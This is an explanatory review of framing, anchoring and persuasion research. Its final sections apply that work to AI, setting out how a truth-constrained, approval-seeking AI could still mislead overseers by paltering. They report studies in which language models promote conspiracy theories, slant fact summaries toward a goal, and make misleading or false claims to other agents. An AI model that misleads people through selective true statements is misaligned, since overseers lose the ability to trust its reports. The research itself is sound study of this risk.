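Giving people both versions of a fact can remove the framing effect. In the disease problem, the effect disappears if the certain option reads "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". This may be because the two options become equally detailed, rather than because the description combines positive and negative words. Kühberger points out that the original wording gives both possible outcomes of the gamble but only half the outcome of the certain option. The effect also disappears when researchers remove part of the gamble's description.

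People who see both wordings don't always choose something halfway between the two. The Geneva doctors who read all three statements rated the drug much as they did when they read only the death rates. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who saw survival figures, alone or with mortality figures, were more inclined towards surgery than those who saw only mortality figures.

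The amount of detail also affects the choice. In a 1990 experiment based on the lung cancer figures, patients who saw both survival and mortality at three dates preferred the treatment people usually choose when shown only mortality. Patients and physicians who saw figures for six dates preferred the treatment people usually choose when shown only survival. Requiring both wordings would stop a speaker from picking the more persuasive one, but the speaker could still influence the choice by choosing how many dates to include.

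## Can an accurate number chosen by someone else bias an expert's estimate?

Seeing a number can pull a person's later numerical estimate toward it, an effect called anchoring. A speaker who words a fact fairly can therefore still bias a listener's estimate by mentioning another number first. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the best-known demonstration, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974. Participants spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

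Researchers often measure the effect with an anchoring index:

Anchoring index = (estimate after the high number − estimate after the low number) / (high number − low number)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the numbers did.

Even a weaker effect can change a decision. Suppose the investor who knows that 55% of projects like this one are good also hears, truthfully, that 80% of a famous fund's projects were good. If the investor's estimate moves a quarter of the way towards that figure, it rises to about 61%. This is above the 60% threshold, so the investor invests and, as with the favourable wording, can expect to lose money.

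Whether the movement is a mistake depends on the kind of number:

- A random number carries no information, so any movement towards it is a mistake.
- A false number, such as an invented rival offer, can mislead someone who has good reason to believe it. Moving towards it may be reasonable given what that person knows.
- A true number picked for its effect may be real evidence. Examples are a genuine listing price, a statutory maximum and the highest award in a comparable case. Some movement is then right, but how much depends on how the speaker picked the number.

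### How a number changes an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. In their account, an appraiser who hears $300,000 and would accept any value from $220,000 to $260,000 adjusts down to $260,000 and stops. Englich points out that this can't easily explain why a plausible number influences estimates, since people have no reason to adjust away from it.

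Another explanation is selective recall. People shown a high price for a house consider whether it could be right, which brings to mind good features such as a new kitchen rather than faults such as a damp cellar. They then base their own estimate on what they have just recalled.

The number may instead change people's sense of the scale, so that they see the case as before but match it to a different figure. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) asked American judges to sentence the same defendant for manslaughter. The 71 judges who answered in years gave an average of 9.7 years, while the 60 who answered in months gave an average of 66.4 months, or about 5.5 years.

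Researchers still disagree about what causes anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, found a pattern that fits adjustment better than selective recall. But *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor. If the scale explanation is even partly right, an expert can understand a case well and still give a distorted number.

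### Estate agents, lawyers and jurors

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents and business students to value a house. Everyone toured it and received information packets that differed only in the listing price. Yiu reports in *Appraisal Bias in Land Premium Valuation* that the agents' estimates were persistently anchored to the asking price. Kahneman later gave the anchoring index as 41% for the agents and 48% for the students, although the agents had insisted they ignored the listing price.

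The researchers had invented the listing prices, but the agents didn't know that, and a genuine listing price can be evidence of what a house is worth. *List Price Information in Residential Appraisal and Underwriting* found that how well listing prices predicted house values in a large metropolitan area varied between parts of the market. The agents were therefore right to move their estimates somewhat toward the listing price. The 41% combines reasonable inference with error, and the experiment can't show how much was error.

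Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, removed this ambiguity by using numbers that participants believed were random. German legal professionals read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, along with a prosecutor's demand for three or nine months on probation. In one experiment, the researchers told participants that the demand was random. In another, junior lawyers set the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded. Those who rolled a nine gave sentences of about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a three. Yet 79% of the junior lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision.

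A plaintiff's request for damages is harder to classify, because a badly injured person has reason to ask for more. Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein (1996) varied the request in a personal injury case and found that larger requests led to larger awards, even when the request was absurdly high. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) notes that a larger request did not make participants think the plaintiff had suffered more, which suggests that they weren't treating it as evidence of harm. But Englich reports that larger requests also made people think it more likely that the defendant had caused the injuries.

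### True numbers in front of judges

Rachlinski and colleagues tested the effect of a true and familiar number, Canada's limit on damages for pain and suffering. Canadian judges know that the limit exists. In the experiment, 115 of them read about a programmer left with headaches, a stiff neck and a sometimes numb hand after a road accident. The researchers expected awards of $30,000 to $50,000. Half the judges also read the exact limit, which was between about $332,000 and $367,000 depending on the year. In a similar experiment, 65 newly elected judges in New York considered the case with or without a hypothetical limit of $750,000.

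| Judges | Who mentioned the limit | Median award without it | Median award with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The defendant | $45,000 | $100,000 |
| Canada | The plaintiff | $87,500 | $97,500 |
| Canada | Nobody in particular | $55,000 | $60,000 |
| New York | Nobody in particular | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Rachlinski and colleagues argue that the limit should not have affected the awards, but they accept that a defendant who mentions it may seem to fear a very large award. The Canadian effect came almost entirely from the version in which the defendant mentioned the limit. When the limit was mentioned without being attributed to anyone, the Canadian median hardly changed, though these groups had only about 15 judges each. The New York judges' awards rose much more, but the limit was new to these judges, so they may have taken it as a clue to what such injuries are worth. These results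 show that a true maximum can raise awards, but not that the whole increase was a mistake.

The same researchers also tested an accurate number that was clearly irrelevant, the sentence a judge had just given somebody else. Newly appointed American military judges sentenced two unrelated defendants, one for threatening someone with an unloaded gun and the other for manslaughter. They gave an average of 1.15 years for the threat when they sentenced it first and 1.61 years when it followed the manslaughter. For the manslaughter, they gave 8.52 years when it came first and 6.65 when it followed the threat. In Arizona and the Netherlands, the order again affected the sentence for the lesser crime but had no significant effect on the sentence for manslaughter. Someone who sets a court's timetable could therefore influence a sentence without telling the judge anything about the case.

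### How far should an expert move?

If an expert's own estimate and someone else's number are both right on average, and their errors are independent, the best estimate is a weighted average. The weight on the other number should be

(variance of the expert's error) / (variance of the expert's error + variance of the other number's error)

When two estimates are equally accurate, each should get half the weight. But a number someone picked for its effect is not right on average.

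Suppose an appraiser's estimates of a house's value have a typical error of $20,000 (the square root of the average squared error). The sale price of any one comparable house differs from the true value by the same typical amount. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The seller mentions one genuine sale, and the appraiser gives its price half the weight in the final estimate.

| How the seller picked the sale | Typical error of the final estimate |
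|---|---|
| At random | $14,100 |
| The highest of 3 | $15,100 |
| The highest of 20 | $21,800 |
| The highest of 20, and the appraiser knows this | $11,300 |

The highest of three sales makes the final estimate about $8,500 too high on average, but the appraiser is still more accurate than before. The highest of 20 is on average about $37,000 above the true value, which raises the final estimate by nearly $19,000, so the appraiser would have done better without it. But an appraiser who knows how the seller chose the sale can subtract the $37,000 first. The sale is then more useful than a random one, because the highest of 20 varies less than a randomly chosen sale does.

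Researchers can test how well people make this distinction by comparing the effects of relevant and irrelevant numbers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) makes this comparison with language models rather than people, subtracting the anchoring index for numbers presented as irrelevant from the index for numbers presented as informative. A judge who weighed evidence properly would have an index of zero for the irrelevant numbers.

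Bystranowski and colleagues made a rougher comparison for legal decisions. In studies that compared people who saw a number with people who didn't, relevant numbers shifted decisions by 0.59 standard deviations and irrelevant ones by 0.52. If people were weighing the numbers as evidence, the gap should have been much larger. However, the studies used different cases and numbers, which may have hidden a real difference. The metastudy varied how informative the anchors were within its own experiments and found that less informative ones had less effect, so people do seem to discount poor evidence, but not by enough.

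Neither comparison shows how far an estimate should move in a particular case. Researchers can check an estimate of a house's value against the eventual sale price, though the listing price may have influenced that too. An award for pain and suffering has no correct amount to check it against.

### How large and reliable is the effect?

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and finds an average anchoring effect of 0.83 standard deviations. The effect remains large after a correction for extensive publication bias, but it is weaker or disappears when the number is random, measures a different quantity or merely happens to be in view.

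Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychology research, also questions whether numbers that people see only in passing have any effect, though it treats classic anchoring as more credible. These doubts matter less when a speaker cites a real listing price or a comparable award, because such numbers are neither random nor incidental. But the doubts make it harder to generalise from the dice experiment, which had only 52 participants.

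The legal meta-analysis covers 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Estimates differed by an average of 0.58 standard deviations between people given a number and people given none, and by 0.91 between people given a high number and people given a low one. Bystranowski and colleagues estimate that these effects would be about 0.40 and 0.62 without publication bias. Legal professionals were slightly less affected than other people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

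Effects on prices seem to be smaller. The economist Zacharias Maniadis reports a meta-analysis of 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for something. The overall effect was moderate and smaller than early studies had found. It was larger when the numbers shown to participants were not random and in experiments outside a laboratory.

An organisation probably can't avoid the problem by choosing experts who are immune to it. According to *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, researchers have no dependable way to tell who is more easily anchored.

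### Warnings, incentives and reasons to doubt the number

Warning people about anchoring does little to reduce it. Englich cites an experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1996) in which forewarning did not reduce the effect. The evidence on paying people for accuracy is mixed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds weaker anchoring in studies with incentives, while Maniadis finds no clear difference. The metastudy tested incentives directly and found little or no effect, which is better evidence than a comparison between studies that differ in many other ways.

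Asking people to consider the opposite works better. In a 2000 study of used-car valuations, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked car experts for reasons the anchor might be wrong, which weakened its effect. The metastudy also found that attempts to reduce bias weakened anchoring. But a judge can't argue that a legal maximum is wrong, only that it has no bearing on a minor injury.

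Rachlinski and colleagues tried giving judges a better sense of the scale of damages awards. They asked 242 Ohio judges how much to award a teacher who had lost an arm. The teacher mentioned a television case in which a similar victim had won an award. Some judges read a low amount for that award, some a high amount and some no amount. Half the judges also read about three awards that courts had upheld on appeal: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1,050,000 for a lost leg with crippling back pain, and $11,000,000 for quadriplegia with brain damage.

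| | Heard $150,000 | Heard no amount | Heard $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median award without the comparison cases | $500,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Median award with the comparison cases | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Without the comparison cases, the median award doubled, but the anchoring index is only about 0.05 because the two television awards were so far apart. The comparison cases removed the effect of the $10 million award on the median, but not the effect of the $150,000 award. The effect of the $10 million award was less certain to begin with, since another statistical test did not detect it. The comparison cases also raised awards among judges who had heard no amount.

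True comparisons can still be useful. *From Meaning to Money* found that meaningful numbers helped mock jurors choose awards that matched their own sense of how much the plaintiff had suffered. But whoever chooses the comparison cases also influences the scale jurors use, and a plaintiff's lawyer would leave out minor injuries with low awards.

### When the number comes from an AI system

Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, partly to judge whether a genetic test will work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate this percentage for 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again with estimates from a working AI system. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

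The AI estimates reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had only ten seconds. In a statistical model of their final answers, the experts' own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. These weights are close to equal, as would suit two independent and equally accurate estimates, so they aren't by themselves evidence of a mistake. Family doctors in a study that Rosbach and colleagues cite gave an AI system's cancer-risk estimate a similar average weight of 0.54.

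Experts should give an AI's estimate less weight when it is wrong, if they have any way of telling. Rosbach and colleagues found that poor AI estimates had less influence, but experts still moved their own estimates towards them.

Some of this movement could have affected a patient's care. One genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, and a sample with fewer can give a falsely reassuring result. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of this threshold. Although the AI made the percentages more accurate on average, these switches corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

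A few of those switches may have had nothing to do with the AI, because experts don't always give the same answer when they see an image twice. The study had no group that repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how many there were.

Time pressure increased the weight experts gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. When experts abandoned a correct answer, their average error was 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, though time pressure didn't make them abandon correct answers more often. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts were more confident with the AI than without it, and they relied on it more in the assessments where they felt most confident.

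## How far can a sender who never lies move a limited receiver?

A seller who mentions only the highest of 20 house sales misleads an appraiser with a true number. Economists have modelled senders who state nothing false but control what the receiver learns. Such a sender can greatly change an ideal Bayesian's decisions without making them worse on average. The sender starts to make the receiver worse off when the receiver lacks one of the ideal Bayesian's abilities.

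### A judge who makes no mistakes

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but by law must report the full outcome.

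Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get a "guilty" result, and the other 40 get an "innocent" result. A "guilty" result makes the probability of guilt 1/2, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

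The judge still decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. The investigation has replaced 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, which this judge considers equally bad. The judge could have ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone, so by Savage's argument the judge can't expect to lose from it.

The prosecutor can't win convictions in more than 60% of cases because a Bayesian judge's posteriors must average to the prior. Each conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5 and the average must be 0.3, so the conviction rate is at most 0.3 / 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging rule is the only constraint, since for any distribution of posteriors that satisfies it, there is an investigation that produces it. The result assumes that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation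 and that the prosecutor can't hide or distort its findings.

### One test reported 200 times

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a receiver who interprets any single signal correctly but treats several as independent. Suppose a state has a prior probability of p, and m signals would separately move it to µ₁, µ₂ and so on up to µₘ. The receiver's final belief in that state is proportional to

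µ₁ × µ₂ × … × µₘ / pᵐ⁻¹

The receiver divides because every µ already includes the prior, which should count only once. It does this calculation for each state and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a test reports "fine" for every good project and for 98% of bad ones. The investor starts with a probability of 1/2 that the project is good, so one "fine" raises it to 1 / 1.98, or 50.5%. The seller then shows the investor 200 accurate reports of that same test result. An investor who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 1 / 0.98 two hundred times and reaches odds of about 57 to 1, or a probability of 98.3%.

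Levy and colleagues prove their result for identical signals by working backwards from the belief the sender wants. To reach 98.3% with 200 copies, each copy alone must move the investor from 50% to 50.5%, as a "fine" result does here. With more copies, the test can be weaker, and a weaker test gives the desired result more often whatever the truth. The test here already returns "fine" for 99% of projects. With enough copies, the sender can produce almost any belief almost every time.

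With payoffs of 20 and −30, this investor loses 4.7 on average, compared with 0 for someone who saw no reports. Twenty-one copies would have been enough to push the investor past the 60% threshold. An investor who guessed that the 200 reports came from ten separate tests would reach a probability of only 55% and not invest, so even a rough allowance for copying can help.

Levy and colleagues also work out the sender's best use of copies when the receiver has two options. With the prosecutor's figures, their formula gives these results:

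| Copies the judge counts as independent | Innocent defendants with a "guilty" result | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| 10 | 92% | 94% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 31% |

With only two copies, the judge would already do better to hear nothing and acquit everyone.

### Ten honest tests that mislead

Copies of one result are enough for a sender who always wants the receiver to hold the same belief, but not for one who wants good projects to look bad and bad ones to look good. A result that favours "good" must be more common for good projects, so copies can fool the receiver at most half the time. To fool the receiver more often, the sender needs several tests whose errors are coordinated.

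Levy and colleagues give an example with ten tests, each of which is right 60% of the time. If the project is good, there is a 1/3 probability that all ten tests return "good" and a 2/3 probability that exactly four return "good" and six return "bad". Each test therefore returns "good" for 1/3 + 2/3 × 4/10 = 60% of good projects, so its stated accuracy is correct. For bad projects, the pattern is reversed.

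An investor who treats the tests as independent sees four "good" results and six "bad" ones and concludes that the project has a 31% chance of being good, but this split occurs only when the project is good. The investor judges the project wrongly two thirds of the time, while someone who knew how the tests were correlated would always be right. As the number of tests grows, the sender can fool the investor almost every time, which Levy and colleagues call full manipulation.

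They describe their analysis as a worst case, because the sender can design as many signals as it likes and the receiver suspects no connection between them. Few real senders could coordinate ten tests this precisely. Repeating one finding in many places is much easier and is enough for a sender who always wants a sale.

### Bets aimed at people who overreact

von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, study an adversary who chooses what to offer rather than what to reveal. An agent privately sees a signal, and the adversary then offers one or more bets. The adversary knows how the agent updates but not which signal arrived. The agent can refuse every bet and get 0.

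An agent who overreacts to any signal can lose an unlimited amount. The adversary can offer a bet that breaks even at a probability between the agent's belief and the correct posterior, and then raise the stakes. The project was such a bet for the investor who overreacted to the weak test. No result of that test could justify taking it, so the investor never makes the loss back.

Other errors leave people open to the same trick. One is confirmation bias that makes someone sometimes misread unwelcome evidence as welcome. Another is starting from a wrong prior, even if the person updates correctly from it. This holds at least with two states and two signals, because one of the signals will always move them too far.

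An adversary can't exploit an agent who underreacts to every signal. Suppose the agent moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior, so a "low" on the lenient test leaves a belief of 1/4 when the correct posterior is 0. The adversary offers a bet that wins 40 if the project is good and loses 10 if it is bad. The agent wrongly takes it after "low" and loses 10. But the agent also takes it after "high", when the belief is higher and the bet is worth 27.5. "High" is twice as likely as "low", so the agent gains 15 on average. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that such gains always cover the losses.

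### A sender who can keep talking

Underreaction can also help a receiver against a sender who controls the information. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to many kinds of mistaken updating. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) applies it to a judge who moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior, when 25% of defendants are guilty. To raise this judge's belief in guilt to the 1/2 needed to convict, the prosecutor needs evidence that would bring a Bayesian to 3/4. The prosecutor therefore gets convictions in only a third of cases, compared with half for a Bayesian judge. Because the evidence is stronger, the halfway judge is right about 92% of the time, compared with 75% for the Bayesian.

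This protection weakens if the prosecutor can send more evidence. When the investigation proves that a defendant is innocent, the halfway judge still thinks there is a 12.5% chance of guilt. The prosecutor can then order further tests that are nearly always accurate, and a run of false alarms will occasionally raise the judge's belief in guilt to 50%. Azrieli and Das prove that the prosecutor always gains something by continuing.

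However, further evidence about an innocent defendant can't, on average, raise the judge's belief that they are guilty. That belief starts at 25%, so it can end at 50% or more for at most half of innocent defendants. The prosecutor can therefore get convictions in at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of all cases, a limit that doesn't apply when the judge neglects correlation.

A judge who gives too little weight to the prior is easier to exploit. Kobayashi (2025) shows in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that an uninformative report can help the prosecutor, because the judge discounts the prior again each time a report arrives. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge replaces the prior odds with their square root at every update. With one report, the prosecutor can get convictions in 76% of cases. If an uninformative report comes first, the judge's belief rises from 30% to 40%,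 and the prosecutor can then get convictions in 87%. The share of correct verdicts falls from 54% to 43%.

### Stories that fit the facts too well

A sender may be able to move a receiver without supplying any information. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021), the receiver already has all the facts, and the sender only suggests a model for interpreting them. A model specifies how likely the facts would be in each state of the world. The receiver adopts whichever model, the sender's or their own, makes the facts more likely, and then updates by Bayes' rule.

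In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. The investor initially thinks every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. In truth, the same rate applied to all five companies, so the sixth has a 4/7 chance of success, or 57%. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If so, the chance is 4/5, or 80%.

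The investor adopts the false reading because it fits the record better. Two failures followed by three successes have a probability of 1/60 if the success rate never changed and 1/12 if it changed after the second company. If success pays 20 and failure loses 30, the investor invests expecting to gain 10, but the true expected result is a loss of about 1.4.

A better fit also limits persuasion, because facts that were already likely shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with a broker selling a fund that had high returns last year. The customer thinks 20% of funds are good, and that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns. This implies that 35% of all funds have high returns, and that this fund has a 43% chance of being good. The customer will buy only if that chance is at least 50%.

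If the broker suggests that only good funds ever have high returns, the customer rejects this reading, because it gives high returns a probability of only 20%. To match the customer's 35%, the broker has to allow that some bad funds do well too. The highest belief the broker can produce is

prior probability of a good fund / probability of the facts on the customer's own reading = 0.20 / 0.35 = 57%

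That is enough to make a sale. It also means people are easiest to persuade when the facts surprise them. More facts may not protect them, because a longer record of successes and failures has more points at which something might have changed.

An entrepreneur who says that the success rate changed, knowing that it didn't, is lying. But they can truthfully point out that the last three companies all succeeded, and the investor may infer from this that the rate changed.

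The receiver in this model can judge explanations but not invent them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare this to an audience that can tell whether a joke is funny but couldn't have written it. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) offers a reason for the difference by proving that finding a persuasive selection or reading of the facts is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. This favours a sender with more time or computing power than the receiver, though the hardest cases may be rare in practice.

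Some evidence suggests that people check explanations against the facts. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) cites experiments by Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) in which participants were remarkably good at rejecting explanations that the data contradicted. This ability does not protect a receiver from the entrepreneur, whose explanation fits the data better than the truth does.

Persuasion of this kind can leave people better off. Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide its effect into what the receiver would gain by replacing their own reading with the true one, and what they would then lose by replacing the true one with the persuader's. A patient who can't interpret a test result may benefit from a doctor's slanted explanation. Persuasion can't help a receiver whose own reading was already correct, and it may leave them worse off.

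### What the sender needs

These results assume the sender knows a lot about the receiver. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge exactly indifferent after a "guilty" result, so a judge who is slightly more cautious than expected will acquit everyone. A prosecutor who fears the judge may require a 60% probability of guilt has to provide better evidence and accept convictions in 50% of cases. The judge is then right 80% of the time instead of 70%. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) shows that the sender can do far worse than the standard model predicts when the receiver only approximately optimizes and the errors go against the sender.

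A persuader who offers interpretations needs less knowledge. In Aina's model, the persuader offers ways of reading events in advance, without knowing what the receiver will see. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a persuader with several receivers does better by telling each one a different story in private, which requires knowing what each one already believes.

Most of these models also have only one sender. Competition reduces persuasion by interpretation, but it doesn't always lead people to the truth. A rival could tell the investor that all five results were bound to happen for reasons unrelated to the entrepreneur's ability. No explanation fits the facts better, and this one makes the record irrelevant, so the investor goes back to the original 50%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this may be why individual persuaders can change people's minds while public debate often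 doesn't. Even an honest adviser may have to offer a false but better-fitting explanation to lead people to the right belief.

A limited receiver sometimes does better than an ideal one. *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025) describes a company that cares only about profit and hires a consultant who cares only about sustainability. Of the possible projects, 30% are profitable, 35% are sustainable and 15% are both. Without advice, the company cancels the project and is right 70% of the time. If the company understands how profit and sustainability are related, it is still right only 70% of the time when the consultant uses their best strategy.

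A company that thinks profitability and sustainability are unrelated expects only 10.5% of projects to have both, so it finds the consultant's advice to go ahead less convincing. To keep the company's trust, the consultant has to recommend 72% of the profitable but unsustainable projects instead of 33%, and the company is now right 75.8% of the time. Senkov and Kerman show that the simpler view helps only if it makes the company underestimate how often its interests match the consultant's. If profitable projects were usually unsustainable, the same mistake would make the company overestimate how often their interests match, and it could end up worse off.

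## What happens when an AI system that says only true things informs people?

In economists' models of persuasion, the sender usually knows how the receiver thinks. Few human senders know that much, but a capable AI system might come closer, because it has more facts available than a person does and developers can train it on records of what has persuaded people. Forbidding the system to state anything false may not be enough to protect an overseer, meaning someone who approves, corrects or stops the system's work partly based on the system's reports.

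### The argument about oversight

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, warn that AI systems may threaten human oversight by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. They make the point in one sentence. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The overseer is boundedly rational, with the limits and biases that earlier sections described.
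2. The system is more capable than the overseer. It has many true statements to choose from and can predict roughly how the overseer will respond to them.
3. The system's training or goal rewards approval, whether or not the work deserves it.
4. A ban on false statements leaves the system free to choose which facts to report, in what order, in what words and in what quantity.

If all four premises hold, the system can make only true statements and still get approval for work that a fully informed overseer would reject. The fourth premise allows many different reports. A system that knows 40 relevant facts and reports six of them can choose those six in about 3.8 million ways. It can put each selection in 720 orders, which makes nearly 2.8 billion possible reports before any choice of wording.

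The conclusion also depends on the other premises. If the system and the overseer have the same goal, the system's freedom to choose which facts to report helps the overseer, who has no time to read all 40. An ideal Bayesian who knew how the system chose its facts couldn't expect to be worse off for reading the report.

### How much persuasion survives a truth instruction

Costello and colleagues come closest to testing the argument on people. They asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants then chatted with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, and rated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. They allowed it to invent evidence in one study and instructed it to always use accurate and truthful arguments in the next.

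| Instructions to GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Must be accurate | 5.9% | 4.55 points | 11.0 points |

The truth instruction removed more than half of the model's power to promote conspiracy theories and little, if any, of its power to argue against them. Part of the drop in its power to promote them occurred because the model didn't try to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the chats where it was told to. In these chats, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average, and the model often started by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

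For the overall average to be 4.55, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other chats. So the model's persuasive effect fell by about 7.4 points in total, of which roughly 4.1 came from weaker persuasion when it did promote the theory and 3.3 from chats in which it didn't. Costello and colleagues likewise estimate that the model kept 64% of its original effect when it argued for the theory.

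The model also didn't keep strictly to the truth. It made about 12 checkable claims per chat, so a rate of 5.9% means about seven false claims for every ten chats. These may have done some of the persuading. However, belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of chats with the most accurate claims, which suggests that true claims can be enough. (Some of those chats may have been about theories with more truth in them, although a fact-check rated 91% of all the theories false.)

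The comparison between the two sets of instructions is weaker evidence than the comparison between arguing for and against, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and the second was about 11 years younger on average. They also treat the second study as exploratory because they did not register its plan separately.

A shift of 4.55 points is small but can change a decision. If the investor with the 60% threshold correctly puts the chance of a good project at 57%, the investor does not invest. A shift of 4.55 points raises that estimate to 61.55%, so the investor invests, with an expected loss of 1.5.

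### What models do with a fixed set of facts

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested how language models use the freedom they still have when they may not say anything false. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone must decide something, such as whether to join a health plan. Each scenario came with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once as neutral decision support and once for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The instructions stated the goal but did not ask for anything misleading.

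The models almost never dropped facts. When given a goal, they included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, compared with 99.3% and 99.6% without one. But the share of summaries that left out at least one fact rose from about 3% to 7%.

The order and wording of the facts changed more. The researchers looked at every pair of one favourable and one unfavourable fact. When the AI system was given a goal, the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often, a statistically significant shift in 11 of the 12 configurations. They also had a language model score the wording of each fact as 1 if it favoured the institution's goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average score rose by 0.20, and the rise was significant in all 12 configurations. One neutral summary listed a family's maximum yearly costs under the health plan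 as $8,900. The version written to increase enrolment listed them as "just $8,900" and described the plan's refusal to cover most care outside its network as an "emergency safety net".

That second summary also included the claim that the restriction keeps premiums low, which wasn't among the facts. So the models were not strictly bound to the truth here either.

Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering consistently distorted less. The setting mattered more. Distortion was strongest in scenarios about the media, the workplace and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal ones.

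As a human check, two annotators compared the neutral and goal-driven summaries in 50 pairs, half with the highest distortion scores and half with the lowest. They judged that the goal-driven summary gave too favourable an impression in 56% of their ratings of high-scoring pairs and 14% of their ratings of low-scoring ones. The annotators had the full list of facts, so they could check each summary against it. Nobody read only a summary and then made a decision, so the study can't show whether the changes in order and wording would have misled anyone.

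The scenarios also gave the models little reason to omit anything, since six short facts fit easily into a summary. A report on a week of an AI system's work would have to leave out nearly everything. The choice of what to include may therefore matter much more in oversight than it did in this test.

### Misleading without instructions to mislead

The models in the conspiracy study and *JANUS* got their goal from their instructions, but in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) the motive came from the task. AI agents acting for the employees of a simulated company had to divide up work. Two of the agents could read private messages in which their employees said they wouldn't work with a colleague who had harassed them. The agents had instructions to keep private matters private, but another agent kept asking why they made their choices.

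Of 140 agents running on seven models, 135 tried to avoid the colleague. Of these:

- 66 misled the others without making a specific false claim, usually by presenting a true consideration as if it were the real reason.
- 41 made false claims, such as that their employee was well prepared for the other task.
- 28 did neither. Most of these declined to explain their preference, which was honest and kept the secret.

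In a further test with 100 agents, the researchers added an instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf. With or without it, about 30 agents made false claims and between 34 and 38 misled without making any. GPT-4o's false claims had fallen by about three quarters when it was instructed to be accurate. The similar instruction here may have had less effect because the agents had a secret to protect.

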